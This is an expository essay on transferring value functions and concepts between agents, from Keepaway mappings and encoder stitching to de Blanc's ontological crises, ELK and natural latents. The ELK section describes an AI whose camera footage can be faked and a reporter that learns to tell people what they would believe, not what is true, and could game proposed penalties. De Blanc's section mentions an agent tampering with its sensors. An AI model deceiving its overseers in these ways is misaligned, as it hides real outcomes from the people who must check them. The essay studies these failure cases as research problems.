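In *Transfer Learning via Inter-Task Mappings for Temporal Difference Learning*, Taylor, Stone and Liu (2007) tried to help agents learn a hard task faster by having them learn an easier one first. Their main test was Keepaway, a part of simulated robot soccer in which keepers try to stop takers from stealing the ball. The agents learn an action-value function Q(s, a), which estimates the future reward from taking action a in state s. With three keepers and two takers, the state consists of 13 distances and angles between players and the centre of the field. Adding players adds state variables and possible passes, so a function learned with fewer players doesn't fit the new states and actions.

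A person therefore writes two mappings by hand. One pairs each state variable of the new task with the most similar variable of the old task, and the other does the same for actions. For example, if the new task has a third taker, the distance to that taker could map to the distance to the second one. The mappings run from the new task to the old one, as in a homomorphism, but nobody checks that rewards and transitions match.

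Several new variables can map to the same old one, so the new state can't be fed directly into the old function. Taylor and colleagues instead reuse the function's learned weights, with a separate conversion for each of the three kinds of function they tested. For example, suppose the old task has one opponent, and a linear function values holding the ball at 0.5 times the distance to that opponent. If the new task has two opponents, both distances map to the old one. Copying the weight gives 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, or 5 when the opponents are 4 and 6 metres away, whereas the old function gives 2 for a single opponent at 4 metres. The new value may well be wrong, but it still rises as the opponents move away, which is useful to a learner that would otherwise start with no preferences.

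The agent then continues training in the new task. Taylor and colleagues warn that the transferred function may at first do no better than random actions, so they measure how long the agent takes to reach a set level of performance. Transfer markedly reduced this time with all three kinds of function.

They also use a stricter measure that includes the time spent on the easier task. Suppose the hard task takes 30 hours without transfer and 20 with it, but the easier task takes 12. Transfer then saves 10 hours for someone who already has the old function, but adds 2 hours for someone who has to train it first.

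Taylor and colleagues call their result an existence proof that such mappings can help in some tasks. They left learning the mappings automatically to future work, so someone still has to know how the tasks are related. Taylor, Whiteson and Stone add in *Transfer via Inter-Task Mappings in Policy Search Reinforcement Learning* that the method works only for agents that learn value functions.

### Stitching one agent's encoder to another's controller

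An agent that plays a game from images has an encoder, which turns each image into an activation, and a controller, which turns activations into actions. If one agent can drive on red grass and another can drive slowly on green grass, joining the first agent's encoder to the second agent's controller might produce an agent that drives slowly on red grass.

*R3L* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) trains every controller on relative representations, which compare each activation with the activations of a set of anchors. The anchors are pairs of frames that show the same moment in two versions of a game. The researchers collect these pairs either by recolouring frames or, if the game is deterministic, by replaying the same actions in both versions.

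The encoder changes throughout training, so the anchors' activations change too, and the controller has to learn from moving reference points. R3L slows this movement by storing an average for each anchor and updating it at every step:

stored activation = α × old stored activation + (1 − α) × current activation

With α = 0.999, about 37% of the original stored activation remains after 1,000 steps. The paper's formula has the two weights swapped, which would replace 99.9% of the stored activation at every step. This is probably a misprint, since it would defeat the purpose of averaging.

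R3L can't use agents that learned from ordinary activations without retraining their controllers. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) remove this restriction in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*. They take two trained agents, run both encoders on paired frames, and fit an affine map from the activations of the encoder they want to use to those of the encoder the controller was trained with. Transferring a probe uses a map in the same direction.

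Both papers test stitching in CarRacing, where the agent steers a car around a track seen from above. The encoders come from agents trained with green, red or blue grass, or with a distant camera. The controllers come from agents trained on the standard task or one of three variants: a slow task that penalises speeding, a scrambled task that reorders the commands, and a task without the "do nothing" command. Where scores were published for several grass colours, the table shows their average.

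| Encoder and controller | Ordinary agent, unstitched | R3L agent, unstitched | Ordinary parts joined directly | R3L parts joined | Ordinary parts joined by a fitted map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any grass colour, standard task | 845 | 813 | 93 | 792 | 819 |
| Distant camera, standard task | 872 | 820 | 73 | 575 | 718 |
| Any grass colour, slow task | 996 | 624 | 109 | 436 | 778 |
| Any grass colour, scrambled commands | 879 | 874 | 127 | 792 | 839 |
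| Any grass colour, no "do nothing" | 889 | 862 | 203 | 823 | 814 |

Joining the parts directly almost always fails. When the grass colour changes on the standard task, both methods keep about 97% of their own unstitched agents' scores. This test is easy because grass colour doesn't affect the rewards or how the car moves. Both methods lose more with the distant camera, which changes the images much more.

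Even before stitching, R3L scores only 624 on the slow task, compared with 996 for ordinary agents, so its low stitched score is partly a training problem. The stitched scores have a standard deviation of over 400 with red or blue encoders, so some agents must have driven well while others failed.

Training on varied images didn't solve the problem either. Ricciardi and colleagues trained an agent with green, red and yellow grass, and it still couldn't drive well when the grass was blue.

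When stitching works, it saves a lot of training. Four kinds of image and four tasks make 16 combinations, which would take 52 hours to train separately. Four agents that cover every kind of image and every task once take only 13 hours. (The paper also claims a saving of 88 hours, but its own figures give 39.)

### Where stitching fails

Results are much worse in games where small mistakes have large consequences. The table gives the range of average scores across combinations of backgrounds. Possible scores run from −21 (worst) to 21 (best) in Pong and from −100 to 100 in Boxing. The unstitched scores for the Atari games (Pong, Boxing and Breakout) come from R3L agents.

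| Game and method | Unstitched | Joined directly | Stitched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, R3L | 20 to 21 | −21 to −20 | −7 to 8 |
| Boxing, R3L | 88 to 95 | −38 to −18 | 11 to 66 |
| Breakout, R3L | 77 to 146 | 7 to 15 | 14 to 71 |
| LunarLander, fitted map | 192 to 221 | −444 to −390 | 8 to 52 |

In Breakout, R3L also hurts training itself, which Ricciardi and colleagues attribute to the many bricks on the screen. Ordinary unstitched agents scored 132 to 298. In LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, they couldn't train R3L agents at all. The fitted map could still be used with ordinary agents, but it barely helped when the controller came from a version with weaker gravity. Those stitched agents scored −242 and −204, compared with −276 and −271 without a map.

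Ricciardi and colleagues found average cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.99 between matching frames after alignment in both CarRacing and LunarLander, so the fit of the map doesn't explain the difference between the games. They suspect that small remaining errors push the lander off course until it crashes, whereas a car that drifts can steer back. If so, developers can't rely on average similarity to predict whether a stitched agent will work, just as they can't rely on it to judge a transferred probe.

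These experiments also provide little evidence about value estimates, which depend on how well the whole agent performs. The controllers' original agents scored about 845 on the standard CarRacing task, but the stitched agents with a distant camera and a fitted map scored 718, so a value estimate carried over with the controller would probably be too high. The R3L agents could have been used to test this, because PPO, the algorithm that trained them, normally learns a value estimate alongside the policy. Neither paper reports a comparison between that estimate and the reward the stitched agent then collects.

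### One value function for several robots

A value model can avoid the mapping problem if every robot gives it the same kinds of input. In *SEEQ*, Singh, Hu and colleagues (2026) built such a model on PaliGemma, a pretrained model that processes images and text. Their value model takes camera images, a written instruction and a proposed sequence of robot movements, and estimates how valuable those movements would be. They trained it on about 40,000 recordings of two-armed robots doing 131 tasks, then fine-tuned it separately for each test task.

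Value estimates are unreliable on long tasks because the reward comes only at the end and errors build up over many steps. SeeQ therefore predicts success at the current subtask, such as grasping a hanger, instead of the whole task. It describes the subtask in words and then estimates the discounted future reward, where the reward is 1 when the subtask ends and 0 before that. Subtasks like grasping and placing also occur in many different tasks, which should make their values easier to reuse. However, the model can assign a high value to a movement that completes the current subtask but makes later ones harder. Singh and colleagues give the example of a robot that knocks over one object while packing another.

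In the tests, an existing robot policy proposed eight sequences of movements at a time, and the robot carried out the one that SeeQ scored highest. This raised successes out of 24 attempts from 10 to 22 for hanging a shirt, from 10 to 15 for sealing a lid, from 9 to 17 for packing groceries and from 5 to 10 for taking apart LEGO.

To see how much the earlier robot data helped, they repeated the shirt task with other value functions:

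| Value function | Successes in 24 attempts |
|---|---|
| None, robot policy alone | 10 |
| SeeQ without training on other robot data | 8 |
| Small network trained only on the shirt task | 16 |
| Full SeeQ | 22 |

The earlier data clearly helped SeeQ, since without it the robot did no better than with no value function. SeeQ's advantage over the small network is less certain. If the two were equally good, Fisher's exact test gives about a 7% chance of a gap of at least six successes in either direction. The comparison also doesn't show that values transfer between robot bodies, because the earlier data added new tasks and many more examples as well as other robots.

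Singh and colleagues tested SeeQ only after fine-tuning it on the target task, using between 97 and 473 recordings. SeeQ also requires a common action format. In the shirt task, it takes each proposed movement as 60 steps of 14 numbers, so a robot with different controls would need some conversion.

### Judging progress on an unfamiliar robot

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested value models on a new robot without adapting them to it. The benchmark has 15 simulated and 20 real tasks, each recorded with a standard two-armed robot and, for this test, with a different one. The models score how far the robot in a recording has progressed towards the instructed goal. This score measures what has already happened, so it is closer to a reward model's output than to a value estimate, and easier to reuse on a robot that behaves differently.

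Four of the tests measure different parts of this ability:

- **Success:** how often a successful attempt gets a higher final score than a failed one.
- **Forward progress:** the rank correlation between score and time during a successful attempt.
- **Reversal:** whether scores rise as a recording plays forwards and fall as it plays backwards.
- **Memory:** the same correlation as for forward progress, in tasks where the scene looks similar at several stages, so that the model has to remember what the robot has already done.

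The table gives scores out of 100, first for the standard robot and then for the other robot. Flora and ProcVLM are specialised robot models, and the rest are general-purpose. ProcVLM received one demonstration of each task on the standard robot, while the others received none.

| Model | Success | Forward progress | Reversal | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | 90 → 92 | 94 → 93 | 83 → 85 | 91 → 82 |
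| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90 → 90 | 99 → 99 | 96 → 96 | 90 → 78 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 89 → 89 | 93 → 93 | 89 → 88 | 52 → 40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88 → 91 | 84 → 86 | 81 → 84 | 56 → 48 |
| ProcVLM | 83 → 84 | 91 → 86 | 91 → 86 | 24 → 15 |

The ability to recognise success transferred well to the new robot. In the four models without demonstrations, the ability to follow progress forwards and backwards also transferred well. Memory transferred worst, with scores dropping 8 to 12 points in all five models. ProcVLM also lost about 5 points on both forward progress and reversal, perhaps because its demonstrations made it too specific to the standard robot.

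Memory scores fell in 16 of the 24 combinations of model and setting that Liu and colleagues tested, and rose in the other 8. The score for one version of TOPReward, which measures how likely a language model is to output that the task is complete, rose from 39 to 81. The two robots' recordings are different, so some of these changes may reflect how hard the recordings were to judge.

A high memory score doesn't prove that a model remembers anything, because a model that simply gives higher scores as time passes would also do well on the memory test. A larger version of TOPReward reached 91 on memory with the standard robot but only 25 on reversal, which suggests it was doing something close to this. Flora and GPT-6.1 Sol scored well on both tests, so their memory scores are more convincing.

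Models also don't always use the instructions they are given. Liu and colleagues kept each recording the same but changed the object, action, placement or constraint in the instruction. Every version of Robo-Dopamine, a model that compares the robot's progress with a demonstration, gave the same score gain for both instructions more than half of the time. These models recognised success on the new robot about as well as on the standard one, but they would often give a robot the same credit for moving the wrong object.

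## What happens when the new system describes the world in different concepts?

An ontology is the set of states or concepts a system uses to describe the world. A homomorphism relates two ontologies whose rewards and transitions are known. But when an agent replaces its model of the world, the new states have no rewards yet, and the old states may have no exact counterparts among them.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, so its goal no longer determines which states are good. Designers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because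 designers care about the world rather than the readings, and the agent might tamper with whatever produces them.

### De Blanc's procedure

De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A matrix A contains the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old model, O₀, has a utility function U₀ that scores every state. The new model, O₁, has different states but the same actions and sensor readings.

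The procedure looks for a mapping φ that gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. It also looks for a mapping in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it needn't be a true inverse. Together they should allow each model to simulate the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, one can translate the current state with φ, apply the old model's transition, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The prediction should be close to what the new model gives directly. The procedure therefore minimises

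Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where D adds up the KL divergences over all starting states. (The paper prints extra mappings in the two sensor terms, but those matrices don't have the right shapes to multiply, and its text describes the version above.) The new utility of a state s is then the average old utility of the states it maps to:

U₁(s) = Σ φ(u | s) U₀(u), summed over all old states u

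The transition terms are an approximate form of bisimulation, but nothing in the objective refers to rewards or utilities.

In de Blanc's example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a simple search from ten random starting points and found several local optima. The table shows the best mapping, with the utilities it gives for the agent's goal and for a second goal in which utility is the distance from the left end.

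| New cell | Old cell | Utility, right end only | Utility, distance from left end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent should therefore go to the new right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc mentions a less natural answer, that the agent should stop one cell short because the corridor is longer than in the old model. The sensor terms rule this out, because if φ sent new cell 4 to the old right end, the old model would predict a view of the end wall where the new model predicts none, and the divergence would be infinite.

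The mapping is much less accurate in the middle of the corridor. When the agent moves right from new cell 2, it always reaches cell 3, but the prediction through the old model gives cell 3 a probability of only 28% and cell 4 the other 72%. De Blanc notes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it, which is true at the ends, but new cell 3 returns to itself only 28% of the time. The goal still transfers because it depends only on the right end, where the mapping is almost exact. A goal of standing in the middle would have transferred less well.

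### Objections to the procedure

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter called the search for specific algorithms "doomed or at least highly premature" because choosing an ontology raises so many hard philosophical problems. Another asked why de Blanc used KL divergence, which isn't symmetric. The objective measures translation in both directions, so exchanging the two models leaves the total unchanged, which makes the asymmetry matter less.

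A more serious problem is that several mappings may fit equally well. Suppose pressing a button moves a diamond from a safe to a van, or back again, and the agent's sensors read the same either way. If the new model also has two states that alternate with the button, two mappings fit perfectly, and one of them gives the agent the goal of having the diamond in the van. Which mapping the search finds would depend on its random starting point.

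A unique mapping that matches the dynamics can also miss what the designers valued. Suppose they want the agent at the right end because there is an exit there, and the new model distinguishes a real exit from a painted one that looks the same to the sensors. Mapping both to the old model's right end best matches the sensor readings, so the painted exit also gets a utility of 1. The old model couldn't represent the difference, so its utility function doesn't specify which exit has value.

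*Why Care About Natural Latents?* acknowledges that two systems' ontologies could in principle differ so much that no faithful mapping connects them, although its author doesn't expect this. De Blanc's search would still return the best mapping it found, and he gives no level of divergence at which the agent should reject the result. A slightly wrong utility function may be more dangerous than a completely scrambled one, because the agent would behave almost as intended and its developers would have less reason to look for a fault.

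Even a correct mapping can give an awkward utility function. Suppose the old model has ten positions on a line, with utility rising from 0 to 9, and the new model divides each position into ten. If every new position maps to the old one that contains it, utility rises in steps, and an agent at position 41 gains nothing until it reaches 50. A stochastic mapping can smooth the steps, as it did for the middle cell of the corridor. But de Blanc's objective doesn't require smoothness, and he leaves open how to handle models whose actions cover different distances or times. One suggestion from LessWrong is to choose the most plausible utility function whose average within each old state equals the old utility, favoring smooth, symmetrical and simple functions. The designers would have to supply those preferences, since the old utility function doesn't contain them.

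The search for the mapping may also not need to start from scratch. The evidence that leads a scientist to a new theory often shows how the old quantities arise from the new ones. Special relativity, for example, came with a rule for combining velocities that agrees with the old rule at low speeds. De Blanc's procedure uses only the two finished models, so it ignores this information.

Not every agent would face the crisis in the form de Blanc describes. As a commenter on LessWrong pointed out, an agent can't abandon its ontology if its prior (the probabilities it starts with) and its utility function both use that ontology. If its prior is flexible enough, it will model its observations using the old concepts. Otherwise, it will become more and more confused. The agent in the four-cell corridor, for example, might explain why it needs four moves to cross instead of three by supposing that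 its moves sometimes fail. Its utility function still applies without translation, but the old concepts may no longer refer to what the designers meant by them.

### A translator and a simulator that agree in training

Developers face a related problem when they want to know what a system has inferred about the world. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that protects a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts the footage that will follow. The AI carries out the actions whose predicted footage looks best to people. Some actions might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a picture of it. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation.

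The obvious solution is to train a reporter, an extra output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is in the room. This is much like training a probe. People can label only the situations they understand, so the reporter has to generalise from those to harder ones.

As a simple test case, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables connected by probabilities. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while people have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's pack". Ontology identification is the problem of matching the variables in one network to those in the other. Here the correspondence is simple because one can search the points for the diamond and check which human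 description fits.

A reporter that uses this correspondence is a direct translator. But training could also produce a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted footage alone. The two give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened.

| Situation | In training? | Is the diamond there? | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
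| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in view of the camera | Yes | No | No | No |
| A thief covers the camera with an obvious fake | Yes | No | No | No |
| A thief covers the camera with a perfect fake | No | No | No | Yes |

Both reporters fit all the training labels, so they have the same loss and the labels can't determine which one training will find. Mistakes in the labels favour the simulator. If people misjudge one training case in a hundred, the simulator reproduces those mistakes and scores 100%, while the translator scores 99%.

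Harder training examples help only up to a point. A person who operates the vault and tries to fool others could label cases they would get wrong, but a simulator that reasons more thoroughly with human concepts would still get these cases right. AI assistants could teach people new concepts, but the predictor may learn some facts about the world with less work than people and their assistants need to discover them. People could also adopt whichever model predicts best, if there were a way to find it. That model might have no variable for the diamond, and then they would face de Blanc's problem themselves.

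Christiano and colleagues also look for penalties that would make training prefer the translator, and describe how each could fail.

| What training penalises | Why this might favour the translator | How a simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator has to contain the whole human model | The translator becomes more complex as the predictor grows, and the simulator doesn't |
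| Computation | The translator can reuse the predictor's inferences | Human reasoning may be cheap to simulate on the training cases |
| Reading the predictor's final results | The translator needs only the variables for the diamond, not the footage | The reporter can answer "yes" as soon as it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe |
| Working with many different predictors | The translator depends on the details of one predictor | A simulator can check for that predictor and answer nonsense for any other |
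| Inconsistent answers across situations | A simple simulator considers each situation separately | A more elaborate one can also make its answers look consistent |

The report considers the penalty on computation more promising than the penalty on complexity, because a training set with hard enough inference problems might make the simulator too slow. *ELK prize results*, a follow-up by the report's publisher, the Alignment Research Center, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are more variable or more sensitive to the predictor's state. A simulator could earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible.

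These are arguments about what could happen, not measurements of what training usually produces. Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible case in which a method fails, because they want a method that still works for systems far more capable than people. They were also very unsure what share of the whole problem ontology identification accounts for, and gave 5% and 50% as possible values. Researchers tested the successfully transferred probes on cases where people already knew the answers. A translator and a simulator would both do well on those cases, so the successful transfers don't distinguish between them.

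### Natural latents

Some concepts are certain to have a translation. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observations with a latent variable, meaning a quantity in the agent's model that the agent doesn't observe directly. Alice wants a latent Λ that she could compute from Bob's latent, whichever one he uses. The guarantee depends on two conditions:

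- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: each observable determines Λ by itself, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature. Given the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk provides almost no information about the state of a distant one.

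If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. When the value of Bob's latent is fixed, mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But redundancy makes them always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant. Alice's latent therefore has a single value for each value of Bob's.

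The converse is also true. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because X₂ is trivially independent of X₁ once X₁ is known, and he could use X₂ for the same reason. If Alice's latent has to be a function of Bob's in every case, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. When both agents' latents are natural, each determines the other.

Suppose two cameras photograph the same wall, and each picture consists of the wall's colour plus its own noise. The colour is a natural latent. If Alice's latent also included the first camera's noise, it would still satisfy mediation, but not redundancy, and Bob couldn't reconstruct it from the colour alone. A reward that depends only on the colour would transfer to any agent whose latent satisfies mediation, because one could compute the colour from that latent and then apply the reward, as de Blanc composes his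 mapping with the old utility function.

### Approximation errors

Real latents meet these conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error with conditional entropy, H(Λ | X), which is the average uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains when X is known. Their bound is

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Here ε_med is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once Bob's latent is known, and ε_red is the largest uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after seeing one of the observables.

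One worked example is a coin with an unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. X₁ and X₂ are two batches of 1,000 flips. Bob's latent is the bias, so mediation is exact. Alice's latent is the median of the first batch, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. The second batch usually has the same median, and knowing that batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent. By the bound, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median, down from 1 bit. The true figure is about 0.04 bits. A standard inequality then implies that the best guess of the median from the bias is wrong at most 6% of the time.

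The bound is an average, so the errors may be concentrated in a few cases. An average of 0.12 bits could mean perfect translation 99% of the time and 12 bits of uncertainty in the remaining 1%. If an agent searches for the states with the highest reward, those few cases could determine what it does.

### What the theorem leaves out

Many pairs of observables have no useful natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be read from each observable and accounts for everything they have in common. Approximate ones are more common, but the two conditions can conflict. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the bias of a die is approximately a natural latent over two batches of 500 rolls. But 500 rolls don't determine the bias exactly, so one has to round it before it can be read from each batch. Coarser rounding makes it easier to read, but leaves the batches correlated within each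 rounded value. Which environments and agents produce many natural latents is an open question, according to a discussion of *Natural Latents The Math*.

The theorem also assumes that each observable at least nearly determines the latent. A broader definition lets the latent be partly random, but it gives weaker guarantees. Wentworth and Lorell's attempted proof that any latent of the broader kind implies the existence of one of the stricter kind had a fatal flaw, according to an update to their forum post on *Natural Latents*.

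The assumption that both agents make the same predictions is harder to relax. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a 2024 forum post, gives a counterexample in which X₁ and X₂ are each a million bits long. Alice is almost certain that X₂ is a copy of X₁, and Bob is almost certain that the two are independent, but each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The KL divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, which is small compared with a million. Alice's natural latent is X₁, while Bob's is empty. Both latents meet the two conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, so latents can differ enormously even when the conditions very nearly hold. The theorem about last-layer activations had a similar problem, because a small KL divergence between predictions didn't guarantee a linear map.

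Commenters replied that Alice and Bob hold very different views of the world, and that two models trained on similar data probably wouldn't differ in this way. The post also describes constructing the latents by redrawing each observable at random given the others, and some guarantee still holds for latents built this way. Its bound weakens as the number of observables grows, and the post calls it mediocre.

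Even an exact guarantee that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists does not provide a way to find the latent among a network's activations. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. The theorem also does not show that the things people value are natural latents.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers some cases in which one latent isn't enough. It allows separate latents for information shared by different groups of observables, such as the centre of one cluster of data points and the common shape of all the clusters. If two agents organise this information as efficiently as possible, their concepts will correspond, though matching one agent's concept may take both a concept from the other agent's model and the more general concepts above it. *Condensation and Relevance* notes that this theory also starts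 from a few variables the agents already agree on.

The vault example lacks that starting point. If the observables are pieces of camera footage, perfectly faked footage doesn't reveal where the diamond is, so redundancy fails in exactly the cases that matter. If such cases are rare, the average error stays small, and the bound allows the translation to be wrong in all of them. If the observables are instead physical parts of the vault, people expect a diamond where the predictor expects none, so their predictions differ and the theorem doesn't apply.
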